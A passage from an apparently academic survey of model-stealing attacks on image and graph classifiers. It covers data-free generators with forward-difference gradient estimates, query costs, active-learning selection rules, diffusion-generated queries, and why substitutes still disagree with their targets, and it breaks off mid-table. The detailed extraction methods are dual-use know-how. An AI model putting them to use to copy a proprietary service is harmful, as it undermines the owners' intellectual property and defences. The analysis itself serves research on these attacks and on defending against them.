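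Training the substitute requires only the target's answers. Training the generator is harder, because the imitator needs to know how the disagreement changes when the generator's parameters $\theta_G$ change. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_G}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G},\qquad x=G(z)$$

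The imitator owns the generator and can compute the second factor exactly. The first depends on the target's parameters, so the imitator has to estimate it from answers. Both papers use forward differences. They nudge the image by a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in $m$ random directions $u_i$ of length one, and measure how much the disagreement changes:

$$\widehat{\nabla}_x\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

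Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The estimate points along $u_i$ if the disagreement rises in that direction, and the opposite way if it falls. A single random direction captures only a small part of the true gradient, and the factor $d$ compensates for this.

### Counting the queries

Each estimate takes $m+1$ queries per image, one for the image itself and one for each nudged version. Truong and colleagues used $m=1$ and alternated one batch of 256 images for the generator with five batches for the substitute. One cycle takes 512 queries for the generator and 1,280 for the substitute, so 71% of the queries go directly into training the substitute. With $m=10$, the share drops to 31%. Nudging every value of the image separately would take 3,073 queries per image, and a budget of 20 million queries would run out after 25 cycles, compared with about 11,000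 at $m=1$.

An estimate from one direction is rough. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the true gradient is typically about 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match. But the estimate nearly always points at least slightly towards more disagreement, and over thousands of cycles that is enough to train the substitute. When Truong and colleagues randomly reversed the estimate half the time, the substitute never got above 20% accuracy. Using more directions did not reduce the number of queries needed. The substitute reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries with one or three directions, and after 20 million with ten.

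### What 20 million queries bought

Truong and colleagues' substitute reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries and 89.9% after 30 million, compared with 95.5% for the target. On SVHN it reached 95.2% after 2 million queries, although querying with noise alone had already given 84.1%.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers measured disagreement. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 76.7%, probably because that measure's gradients shrink as the two models come to agree, leaving the generator little to learn from. The better measure was the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' logits. The target returned only scores, so the researchers estimated its logits by taking the logarithm of each score and subtracting the average of the logarithms. Scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, give logits of about 1.07, −0.19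 and −0.88. This recovers the true logits almost exactly when they average close to zero, as they did in the three networks tested. Without the subtraction, accuracy was 73.2%.

In *MAZE*, Kariyappa and colleagues report substitutes with between 90% and 99% of the target's accuracy on four image tasks. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the method from the paper, without its code, and reached at most 45.6% on CIFAR-10. They also report that one random direction is enough, whereas *MAZE* reports that training failed on CIFAR-10 with so few. This training is evidently sensitive to its settings, and Truong and colleagues say that their query budgets exclude the queries spent on finding good settings.

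Where related photographs existed, querying with them was more efficient than querying with generated images. In the same paper, a substitute trained with 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs reached 93.5% accuracy, higher than one trained with 30 million generated images. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) also contrasts the millions of queries that generators need with the thousands that *Knockoff Nets* needs. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of image services at one or two dollars per 1,000 queries, so their 60,000 queries would cost at most $120, while 20 million would cost between $20,000 and $40,000.

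Access to a few real images reduces the number of queries needed. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave the imitator 100 of the target's training images and also trained the generator to produce similar ones, the substitutes reached between 97% and 100% of the target's accuracy with 2 to 24 times fewer queries.

### When the target returns only a label

Forward differences don't work if the target returns only a label. A nudge of 0.001 almost never changes the label, so the measured change in disagreement comes entirely from the substitute. The imitator can compute the substitute's gradients without any queries, so it learns nothing from the extra ones. When later researchers ran Truong and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 with labels only and 250,000 queries, the substitute was 12.4% accurate. The small number of queries also contributed to that failure.

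Later methods therefore train the generator on models the imitator owns. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* uses the substitute's gradients in place of the target's. It also trains the generator to produce images that resemble a public image collection, which can be completely unrelated to the target's task. Even artificial pictures of overlapping shapes on a plain background help. From them the generator learns basic features of images, such as edges and patches of even colour, so the imitator sends fewer queries that are just random noise.

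DisGUIDE, a disagreement-guided method from 2023, trains two substitutes on the target's answers and rewards the generator for images on which the two differ. The imitator has full access to both substitutes, so it can compute the generator's gradients exactly without querying the target. Because many functions fit the same answers, two substitutes can match every answer so far and still disagree on a new image. At least one of them must then differ from the target on that image, and querying it shows which. The reward does not guide the generator toward images on which both substitutes make the same mistake.

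### Overfitting to the generator

A substitute trained this way learns only from the images its generator produces. If the generator makes only images that the target labels "frog" or "bird" for a while, the substitute can match every label with a crude rule, such as labelling greenish images as frogs, and learn nothing about ships. If the generator then moves on to ships and lorries, the substitute may lose what it had learned about frogs, because the new batches don't reinforce it. At each stage the two models agree closely on the latest images, but their agreement on photographs may be low or falling.

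The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep the old queries. *MAZE* stores each generated image with the target's answer and regularly retrains the substitute on a sample of them, without further queries. This does not help with images the generator never made. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between their generated images and CIFAR-10 photographs, so anything the substitute learned about real objects came from images that did not look like them.

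Such an imitator also has no good way to notice the problem. Held-out images from the same generator can badly overstate fidelity, as they did for Oliynyk and colleagues. The published accuracy curves come from real test images, so an imitator that has none cannot use such a curve to decide when to stop training.

### Making each query count

One way to save queries is to make the generated images more like the target's training data. Inversion does this by training a network to turn a set of the classifier's scores into an image that would produce them. *InverseNet*, a 2021 method by Gong, Chen and colleagues, collects images on which the target is highly confident, uses them to train such a network, and queries the target with the reconstructed images. The reconstructions are only approximate because ten scores cannot determine 3,072 pixel values. The network fills in the rest with details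 typical of the images it was trained on, so the reconstructions are likely to leave out unusual cats and oddly angled ships.

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, instead try to get more out of each query when the target returns only labels. They argue that earlier generators waste queries on images that the substitute already classifies confidently, where the target usually gives the same label. Their method, QEDG, trains the generator with three losses:

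$$\mathcal{L}_G=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

The first term is used to produce images that the substitute assigns to a chosen class. The second is the variance of the substitute's scores across classes, and lowering it moves the images towards the substitute's decision boundaries. The third pushes images of the same class apart along those boundaries.

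QEDG also adds training images that it never sends to the target. If the substitute and target give a generated image the same label, QEDG flips or rotates the image and reuses the label. If they disagree, it trains on the original only, with five times the weight. Pei and colleagues thus copy labels only for images where they expect this to be safe. In their tests, the target's labels for the agreed images rarely changed after a flip or a small rotation. They attribute this to such images lying further from the target's boundary. That explanation fits poorly with the second loss, which is designed to put images near the substitute's boundary, because the two boundaries should converge as the substitute improves.

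The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 substitutes trained with different parts of the method.

| Variance loss | Diversity loss | Unqueried copies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 23.1% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 31.2% |
| No | Yes | No | 40.8% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 41.9% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 38.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 43.8% |

Generating diverse images helped by far the most, which fits the explanation that the substitute overfits to a narrow generator. Without diversity, the variance loss pushes the images towards the one point where all the classes meet. Adding unqueried copies raised accuracy by 8 points without diversity and by 1 to 5 points with it. Once the images were diverse, moving them towards the boundary made little difference, and it lowered accuracy when the copies were left out.

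The full method reached 43.9% with 30,000 queries, while the best competing method reached 39.5% with 50,000. Pei and colleagues also report a consistency score of 39.5%, which appears to be Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. For ten equally common classes, that corresponds to agreement on about 45% of images. Using a thousand real CIFAR-10 photographs, and also using only labels, a SimpleNet substitute reached 50.4% fidelity to its SimpleNet target. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that a generated image is of little use as a query if its generator has never seen a photograph.

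### Generators that have already seen photographs

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion have learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures to turn a description into an image, by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, used one to copy classifiers that return only labels:

1. They gave the diffusion model prompts such as "a photo of a church", one for each class name.
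2. They trained the substitute on the resulting images, with the class names as labels. This takes no queries.
3. They sent the target an equal number of generated images from each class and trained the substitute further on its answers.

The substitute reached 81.5% accuracy after 5,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 target that was 93.9% accurate. With the same number of queries, DisGUIDE reached 12.6%, and the methods of Truong and colleagues and of Kariyappa and colleagues reached about 10.5%, which is close to guessing. The older methods were still at least 20 points behind when allowed up to 500,000 queries.

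The queries contributed little to this lead. The substitute was already 80.6% accurate before its first query, and 5,000 queries added less than a percentage point. With 200,000 queries, it reached 87.9%. Queries helped more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 45.5% with no queries to 60.5% with 150,000.

An untrained generator has to learn what a photograph looks like through queries, and its only feedback is a rough measure of whether the substitute and the target disagree. Its early images are close to noise, and Truong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 substitute learned nothing from noise. A diffusion model can already produce recognisable images of ships and frogs for the first query. It also links images to class names, so the substitute can learn most of the task without the target.

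The diffusion model cannot supply anything specific to the target, such as which cats the target mistakes for dogs. The main results give accuracy, which does not determine fidelity. Before any queries, the target is right on 93.9% of images and the substitute on 80.6%, so fidelity could be anywhere from 74.5% to 86.7%. After 5,000 queries, it could be anywhere from 75.4% to 87.6%. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so we cannot tell from the accuracies whether the 5,000 answers made the substitute a closer copy.

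The method also requires the imitator to know the class names, which Orekondy and colleagues assumed were unknown, and to have a diffusion model that can generate images of those classes. All seven collections that Shi and colleagues tested show everyday objects and animals. If the target classifier graded retinal scans, a general-purpose diffusion model might draw the five grades of eye disease badly, and an imitator without real scans would have trouble noticing.

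## Augmentation against better-chosen queries at a fixed budget

Many experiments with synthetic queries measure how much a substitute improves as the imitator makes more of them. The improvement could come from the way the images are made or from the larger number of answers, because every altered or generated image with a fresh label adds one more answer from the target. When Papernot and colleagues expanded 150 scanned digits to 9,600 images, the substitute became much more accurate, but it also had 64 times as many answers to learn from.

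Let $F_{\text{rand}}(n)$ be the substitute's fidelity after $n$ random queries from a pool of images, and $F_{\text{aug}}(n)$ its fidelity after $n$ queries that include altered copies. If an imitator has made $n$ random queries and spends $m$ more on augmentation, the gain splits into two parts:

$$F_{\text{aug}}(n+m)-F_{\text{rand}}(n)=\underbrace{\big[F_{\text{rand}}(n+m)-F_{\text{rand}}(n)\big]}_{\text{more answers}}+\underbrace{\big[F_{\text{aug}}(n+m)-F_{\text{rand}}(n+m)\big]}_{\text{augmentation}}$$

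Only the second part measures what augmentation adds. A fair test therefore fixes the total number of queries, including altered copies, and compares augmentation with random queries from the same pool. This comparison only makes sense if the pool is larger than the budget. An imitator with only 100 digits has no more natural ones to send, so altered copies may be the best use of the remaining queries.

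### Altered copies against selected images

Oliynyk and colleagues ran this test with a pool of 45,000 generated images, their three CIFAR-10 targets and a pretrained ResNet-18 substitute. They compared random queries with two alternatives:

- With adversarial augmentation, the imitator picks random images in each round and computes the smallest change to each that alters the substitute's label, using an algorithm called DeepFool. The imitator then sends both the original and the altered copy, so half of the queries after the seed set are altered copies.
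- With active learning, the imitator finds the images closest to the substitute's boundary, takes twice as many as the round allows, and keeps the half that best covers the range of images.

The table gives the change in fidelity, in percentage points, compared with using the same number of random queries. Active learning has no entry at 45,000 queries because it would select the whole pool.

| Queries | Active learning: SimpleNet | Active learning: ResNet-34 from scratch | Active learning: pretrained ResNet-34 | Altered copies: SimpleNet | Altered copies: ResNet-34 from scratch | Altered copies: pretrained ResNet-34 |
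|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +1.1 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| 5,000 | −0.2 | +3.1 | −2.2 | −3.0 | +0.9 | −3.2 |
| 10,000 | +3.3 | +5.2 | +5.0 | −3.8 | +2.8 | −0.2 |
| 20,000 | +1.2 | +2.6 | +4.5 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| 45,000 | – | – | – | −1.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

Active learning did better than altered copies in all 12 direct comparisons. Its average gain over random queries was 3.6 points with 10,000 or 20,000 queries, but 0.3 points with 1,000 or 5,000. Altering the images that active learning selected gave mixed results, from −2.8 to +5.6 points. Each figure comes from a single trained substitute, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

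In these results, comparing augmentation with a smaller number of random queries makes it look better than it is. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, going from 5,000 random queries to 10,000 queries with altered copies raised fidelity from 69.5% to 76.2%. But 10,000 random queries gave 73.4%, so 3.9 of the 6.7 points came from having more answers. For SimpleNet, the same step lowered fidelity from 70.6% to 69.1%, while 10,000 random queries raised it to 72.9%.

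Altered copies probably do badly because each one takes the place of a different image in the query budget. DeepFool's changes are also tiny. In a separate test, at most 16% of the alterations that fooled a substitute also fooled the target. If the same was true during training, the target usually gave a copy the same label as its original. That label corrects the substitute's boundary near one image but provides no information about other kinds of image. Copying the original's label would then have been mostly right too, without using any queries.

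Replacing the generated images with equally many CIFAR-10 photographs raised fidelity by 13 to 25 points, a far larger effect than either method had. Selection also helped less once the images were photographs. For the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, the best results that Oliynyk and colleagues list for any of their methods beat random queries by at most 1.7 points for CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points for CINIC-10.

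One possible reason is that selection changes the query distribution. The generated images are mostly easy, so picking the hard ones may bring the queries closer to real photographs. Random CIFAR-10 queries already match the test distribution, so selection can only move them away from it. This would also explain why, for both ResNet-34 targets, 10,000 selected images gave a closer copy than the full pool of 45,000. Oliynyk and colleagues did not test this explanation.

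### Rules for choosing queries

The active learning in that experiment came from ActiveThief, which Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) developed in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* for targets that return only labels. It follows the usual imitation loop, starting from random queries. In each round, the current substitute classifies every image in the pool, which requires no queries to the target, and a selection rule uses these outputs to choose the next batch.

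With 30,000 queries, Pal and colleagues report 4.7 times as much agreement on image tasks as with random noise, and 2.1 times as much on text tasks. Both methods use the same budget, but they differ in the source of the queries as well as the selection rule. Photographs are much better queries than noise for most image classifiers, so these ratios do not measure how much the selection rule helped.

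Most rules use uncertainty, coverage or disagreement. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the substitute's scores:

$$H(x)=-\sum_c S_c(x)\log S_c(x)$$

An imitator can query the images whose scores have the highest entropy. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06. A variant called margin sampling picks the images whose two highest scores are closest.

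Coverage rules ignore the scores and spread the queries over the pool. They represent each input by a list of features $\phi(x)$, usually from a layer inside a network, and look for a set $C$ of $k$ points close to all the inputs. Two common versions define closeness differently:

$$\text{k-centre: }\min_{C}\ \max_x\ \min_{c\in C}\|\phi(x)-c\|\qquad\qquad \text{k-means: }\min_{C}\ \sum_x\ \min_{c\in C}\|\phi(x)-c\|^2$$

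K-centre minimises the largest distance from any input to its nearest centre, so it can use a whole query on one outlier. K-means minimises the sum of squared distances over all inputs, so a dense group of ordinary inputs has more influence than a single outlier. The K-means centres are averages, so the imitator queries the real input nearest to each one.

Disagreement rules require several substitutes trained on the same answers. The imitator queries the inputs to which they give the most varied labels.

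### Ten or a hundred queries

How well an uncertainty rule chooses queries depends on the substitute that computes the scores. Suppose none of the first 20 images shows a ship. The substitute may then confidently label every ship an aeroplane, so ships have low entropy and the imitator never queries them. The images with high entropy lie near an almost arbitrary boundary, and many of them may be nearly identical. Oliynyk and colleagues similarly suggest that active learning fails at small budgets because the seed set is too small for the substitute to learn which images are valuable.

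The clearest evidence comes from graph neural networks, which classify each node in a graph using its own features and those of its neighbours. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, and the classifier might predict its subject. Each query returns the label of one node.

Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, allowed the imitator 100 queries, or only 10 for small citation networks. The method has three steps:

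1. The imitator computes features for every node without querying the target. For the larger graphs, a network with random weights turned out to be good enough. For the small ones, the imitator first trains the network on the graph itself, without labels.
2. K-means divides the nodes into as many clusters as there are queries, and the imitator queries the node nearest the centre of each cluster.
3. The imitator trains a small classifier on those features and the target's labels.

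The table gives fidelity after 100 queries on two networks of academic authors, averaged over three runs.

| Selection rule | Physics | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.8% | 74.5% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Margin | 83.4% | 76.1% |
| K-centre | 77.8% | 55.0% |
| K-means | 92.7% | 79.2% |

Choosing queries by entropy did worse than choosing them at random, by 34 points on one network and 16 on the other. K-centre also did badly, which suggests that with so few queries it is better to cover typical nodes than extreme ones. K-means did better than random selection on all five of the larger graphs, by 2 to 6 points.

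The advantage of k-means can be larger with 10 queries. On Cora, a citation network with seven subjects, k-means raised fidelity from 56.3% to 69.6% for one pairing of target and substitute. If the seven subjects were equally common, 10 random queries would miss 1.5 of them on average. The substitute cannot learn a class that never appears among the target's answers. Podhajski and colleagues confirmed on the computer science network that small k-means selections include more classes than random ones.

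The imitator in these experiments has the large advantage of drawing its nodes from the same dataset as the target's training nodes. K-means would spread queries just as evenly over a pool of irrelevant inputs.

### Five substitutes instead of one

With few answers, a single substitute can overfit in ways the imitator cannot detect. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues trained five pretrained networks of different designs on the same answers. They used the networks both to choose queries and to make the final predictions by majority vote. All five networks fit the answers but tend to make different mistakes on other inputs, so a vote can cancel some of each network's errors.

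The experiments used two selection rules. The first calculates the entropy of the networks' votes. If four networks label an image "ship" and one labels it "lorry", the vote shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. The second averages the networks' scores and calculates the entropy of the average. The rules give different results when the networks agree on a label but are all unsure. If each gives "ship" 0.55 and "lorry" 0.45, the vote entropy is zero but the entropy of the averaged scores is 0.69.

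The table gives agreement with a ResNet-34 target after 30,000 queries from ImageNet. The last row gives the best result for the ResNet-34 among the five models, measured alone, without the five models' vote.

| Substitute and selection rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 256 kinds of object | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-34, random | 76.9% | 42.8% | 61.2% | 36.9% |
| One ResNet-34, entropy | 75.3% | 40.8% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
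| One ResNet-34, k-centre | 75.7% | 42.8% | 61.2% | 37.7% |
| Five networks, averaged scores | 83.0% | 49.9% | 64.9% | 41.7% |
| Five networks, votes | 83.8% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-34 member alone | 75.3% | 44.4% | 61.9% | 39.2% |

Selecting queries by entropy did worse than selecting them at random on all four tasks, even with 30,000 queries. This may be partly because most photographs in the ImageNet pool show none of the target's classes, so the substitute's prediction can have high entropy simply because the image is irrelevant.

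In seven of the eight comparisons with random selection, the five networks together did better than a single ResNet-34 by 4 to 7 points. But most of that gain does not seem to come from better queries. The ResNet-34 member learned from the queries the five networks had chosen, and its agreement was between 1.6 points lower and 2.3 points higher than that of a ResNet-34 trained on random queries. On CIFAR-10, another member, an EfficientNet, reached 87.1% alone, higher than the five networks' combined vote. Jindal and colleagues do not report an EfficientNet trained on random queries, so a better pretrained network might account for much of the improvement.

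Voting appears to reduce overfitting somewhat. On CIFAR-10, the members' best figures averaged 77.7%, compared with 83.8% for the vote. If their errors were independent, a majority would agree with the target more than 90% of the time. But the five networks learned from the same 27,000 answers and started from ImageNet weights, so they share many mistakes, which a vote cannot correct.

### Augmentation that uses no queries

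Altered copies did badly in the equal-budget test partly because each one used up a query. Augmentation with copied or guessed labels leaves the whole budget for natural inputs, so comparing substitutes trained with and without augmentation is automatically fair.

*Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) makes this comparison on graph networks. It limits the substitute to 5% of the nodes in the target's training graph, which is 135 papers for Cora and 687 products for a network of computer goods. Its method applies mixup to the features the substitute computes for two nodes with different labels. Blending the raw inputs would make little sense because they are mostly lists of which words a text contains.

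Without mixup, fidelity fell by 3 to 19 points on Cora and by 2 to 6 points on the product network, depending on the target's design. Removing mixup made less difference on two larger graphs with fewer classes. The largest losses were on the graph with the fewest answers, where a substitute is most likely to overfit.

After using up the query budget, Jindal and colleagues took unqueried ImageNet photographs to which all five networks gave the same label with at least 90% confidence, distorted them strongly, and trained on them with that guessed label. This raised agreement on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but lowered it on the 256 kinds of object, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.9. They attribute the losses to class imbalance, because the networks were confident mainly about a few classes and the new images reinforced those at the expense of the others.

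Song and colleagues also compared their method with a more elaborate selection rule, *CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). *CEGA* combines three rankings, which favour nodes that are central in the graph, nodes the current substitute is uncertain about, and nodes unlike those already queried. With almost the same number of queries, *CEGA* reached 28% to 45% fidelity on Cora and 51% to 77% on the product network. Song and colleagues' method, which has no selection rule, reached 74% to 76% on Cora and 73% to 89% on the product network.

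This suggests that at this budget, how an imitator trains on the answers can matter at least as much as which nodes it queries. It does not show that selection is useless, because the two methods also train their substitutes differently, and Song and colleagues gave CEGA only labels, although its designers had assumed it would receive scores.

### Is access to the right inputs what decides success?

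*Beyond Labeling Oracles* makes the strongest case that selection rules and synthetic queries matter less than is often claimed. It argues that an imitator succeeds mainly because it already has inputs from the target's distribution, and that the target does little more than label them.

The main experiment gave the imitator a random share of the images used to train a CIFAR-10 target that was 95.5% accurate. The substitute was 79.2% accurate with 10% of the images, or 5,000 queries, and 92.1% accurate with half of them. Other imitators filled the rest of a 50,000-query budget with images from elsewhere. One that used 500 of the original images and 49,500 photographs of house numbers reached 75.3%, less than the imitator with 5,000 original images reached using a tenth of the queries. Unrelated images helped a lot when the imitator had few original ones, but they added at most 1.4% when it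 had half of the original images.

In a second experiment, the researchers examined why unrelated queries help by making the target give misleading but plausible answers to inputs it was not confident about. Unrelated queries then helped much less, and in some cases made the substitute worse than one trained only on the original images. Such queries therefore help only as far as the target's behaviour on them reflects its behaviour on the inputs that matter.

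The paper also compares the cost of querying with that of commercial labelling, which would be about $2,400 for CIFAR-10. An imitator who needs 20 million generated queries saves money only if each costs less than $0.00012, while one who needs 3,000 original images could pay up to $0.80 per query.

The equal-budget results for photographs fit this argument well. Using CIFAR-10 queries gave results 13 to 25 points higher than using generated ones, while active learning improved the results from generated queries by at most about 5 points. The paper notes that active learning research on CIFAR-10 also reports gains of at most 7% when 5% of the images have labels.

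The graph experiments fit less well. All the selection rules had access to the same nodes from the right distribution, yet fidelity on the physics network ranged from 54% to 93%. Access to the right inputs evidently isn't enough when the imitator can query only 100 of them and chooses badly. The paper's CIFAR-10 results don't cover budgets this small, because the smallest nonzero share of original images it reports is 1%, or 500 images.

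The claim that the target only supplies labels is harder to accept for fidelity, which the paper doesn't measure. The evidence is that substitutes trained on the target's scores, the target's labels and the true labels were about equally accurate. But the queries were the target's own training images, and a network usually classifies nearly all of those correctly. The target's labels would then be almost identical to the true ones, so the comparison could hardly have found a difference between them.

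If the target is accurate, true labels may still be nearly as good as its answers for fidelity. In the ImageNet experiment of Jagielski and colleagues, a substitute trained on the original labels agreed with the target almost as often as one trained on the target's answers. But true labels limit fidelity when the target is inaccurate. The eye disease classifier that Orekondy and colleagues copied was right on 58.1% of its test images, so a substitute that always gave the true label would agree with it on only 58.1% of them. A closer copy has to learn from the classifier's own answers.

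## Why augmented substitutes still disagree with the target

An imitator with plenty of queries can send the target a wide variety of inputs, both natural and altered. The counting bound suggests that as the substitute matches more of the target's answers, it should disagree less on further inputs of the same kind. In experiments with trained networks, some disagreement usually remains, even when the imitator has the target's own training images.

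### Repeating the same training run

Jagielski and colleagues trained substitutes with the exact training images and settings of a Fashion-MNIST classifier, but the substitutes agreed with it on only 93.4% of test images. The substitutes did not share the target's random choices, which were the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training images.

The researchers then fixed these choices, separately and together, and repeated each arrangement ten times.

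| Random choices held fixed | Test images | Adversarially altered images | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Starting values | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Image order | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Both | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

With both fixed, the only randomness left came from the graphics processors, which can round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Agreement on test images rose by just 0.3 points. The paper describes these figures both as agreement among the ten runs and as fidelity to the target. If they measure fidelity, the training labels also differed, because the target learned from the dataset's labels and the substitutes learned from the target's answers.

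The models were about 90% accurate on the test images. If the substitute and the target are each right on 90% of images and agree on 93.4%, the substitute must match the target on at least 96% of the images the target gets right, but on only 34% to 67% of the images the target gets wrong.

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an imitator with the exact training set cannot exceed about 93.4% fidelity. That limit may hold for this classifier and training method, but it is not general, since their MixMatch substitutes reached 97.6% on house numbers. They also found that agreement was easiest on images typical of their class, so the limit probably depends on how many unusual images the test set contains.

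Letting several substitutes vote reduces only the randomness that comes from training the substitutes. The target comes from a single training run, and a vote does not reveal how the target happened to classify the doubtful cases after that run. Recovering the target's weights directly avoids this problem.

### Right answers and mistakes

Oliynyk and colleagues measured separately how well substitutes copy a target's right answers and its mistakes. With $A$ for the target's accuracy, $F$ for fidelity and $J$ for joint accuracy, the share of images that both models get right, the two rates are

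$$\text{right answers copied}=\frac{J}{A},\qquad \text{mistakes copied}=\frac{F-J}{1-A}$$

They report these rates for their three CIFAR-10 targets after 45,000 queries, when each substitute had the same design as its target. The other rows apply the same formulas to their results for fewer queries.

| Queries | SimpleNet: right answers | SimpleNet: mistakes | ResNet-34 from scratch: right answers | ResNet-34 from scratch: mistakes | Pretrained ResNet-34: right answers | Pretrained ResNet-34: mistakes |
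|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 28% | 82% | 32% | 83% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 76% | 38% | 91% | 30% | 92% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 43% | 95% | 31% | 94% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 90% | 44% | 97% | 26% | 97% | 49% |
| 45,000 | 95% | 44% | 98% | 21% | 98% | 51% |

As the number of queries rose from 10,000 to 45,000, the substitutes copied more of the targets' right answers but hardly any more of their mistakes. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the share of copied mistakes fell. That target misclassified 639 of the 10,000 test images. After 45,000 queries, its substitute repeated 135 of those mistakes, classified 452 of the images correctly and gave the other 52 a different wrong label. The substitute had become the better classifier because it started from pretrained weights and the target did not.

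The choice of queries may explain part of the disagreement. The imitator sent the targets' own training images, so the answers probably contained few mistakes for the substitutes to copy.

To test whether fresh images help, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained teachers, each an ensemble of 56-layer ResNets, on one half. Students trained on the teacher's answers for the unseen half agreed with the teacher more often than students trained on its answers for the half it had seen, but they were less accurate. Using both halves gave the best results, but agreement was still only about 85%. Fresh images therefore help a substitute learn what is specific to the target, but theustitute remains far from a faithful copy.

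Oliynyk and colleagues also conclude that the target's accuracy limits fidelity. This is a strong tendency, but fidelity can exceed the target's accuracy when the substitute copies the target's mistakes. One of their ResNet-34 substitutes agreed with the SimpleNet target on 91.95% of test images, slightly more than the 91.76% that SimpleNet classified correctly.

### More images to match, and a worse match on them

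In one easy case, Stanton and colleagues found that more queries produced a nearly perfect copy. They trained a small network, LeNet-5, on 200 handwritten digits, and it reached about 85% accuracy. They then trained a student of the same design on its outputs for the 60,000 MNIST training digits and up to about 700,000 images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, the two networks agreed on over 99% of test digits.

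The same approach worked much less well on CIFAR-100, with a 56-layer ResNet as both teacher and student. The researchers added up to 50,000 images from a generator trained on CIFAR-100. As they added more, agreement on test images rose but stayed below 80%, while agreement on the student's training images fell to 95%.

The student matched its teacher less closely on the training images when augmentation was heavier. With ordinary crops and mirroring, agreement was almost perfect. With rotations, upside-down images or colour changes, it was between 80% and 90% on the altered training images, and with all of these combined, it dropped to 60%. Yet the combination gave better agreement on test images than some milder augmentations that the student had fitted more closely.

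Augmentation can reduce one of the three parts of disagreement, the sampling gap, while increasing another, the fitting error. In the experiment with generated images, the student failed to fit 5% of the teacher's answers but disagreed with the teacher on more than 20% of test images. Most of the test disagreement therefore came from inputs outside the training set.

Stanton and colleagues nevertheless identify optimisation, the search for good parameter values, as the main obstacle. They reason that a student must at least match the teacher on the training images before it can match it everywhere. A student of the same design has enough capacity to do so, because the teacher's own weights are a perfect solution. They examined why training misses that solution using a smaller, 20-layer ResNet and only crops and mirroring:

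- After 300 passes through the data, student and teacher agreed on 79.0% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, they agreed on 83.3%. Switching to Adam, another common optimiser, made agreement worse.
- The researchers then started the student at a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With up to 25% of the teacher's weights, training still ended at a poor match. With 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.
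- Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no difference. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can fail to find a perfect copy of the target, even when one exists, unless it starts near that copy. This failure matters most when the imitator has many varied answers from the target. An imitator with only a thousand answers can usually fit them all, and it then disagrees with the target because those answers don't fully determine how the target classifies other inputs.

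### Transfer or regularisation?

A student can benefit from a teacher without copying it. Soft scores discourage overconfidence, and this may improve accuracy whatever the scores contain. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* tries to separate this general regularisation from the transfer of a particular teacher's behaviour. With $y$ for the true label, $H$ for cross-entropy and $\alpha$ for the weight on the teacher, its students minimise

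$$(1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

The researchers compared these students with two controls:

- An independent model had the same starting values as the teacher, but saw the training images in a different order and learned only from the true labels.
- A uniform control used the same loss as the students, but with the teacher's scores replaced by equal scores for every class. This keeps the softening effect and removes all information about the teacher.

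A result counted as transfer only if the students were significantly closer to the teacher than both controls on most of the similarity measures. The experiments involved training more than 4,000 models across images, sound and text. The table gives averages over ten runs for one teacher per task, with $\alpha=0.9$ for the students and 0.1 for the uniform control. The student was smaller than its teacher on ImageNet and had the same design as its teacher on the other tasks.

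| Task | Agreement: independent | Agreement: uniform | Agreement: student | Accuracy: independent | Accuracy: uniform | Accuracy: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
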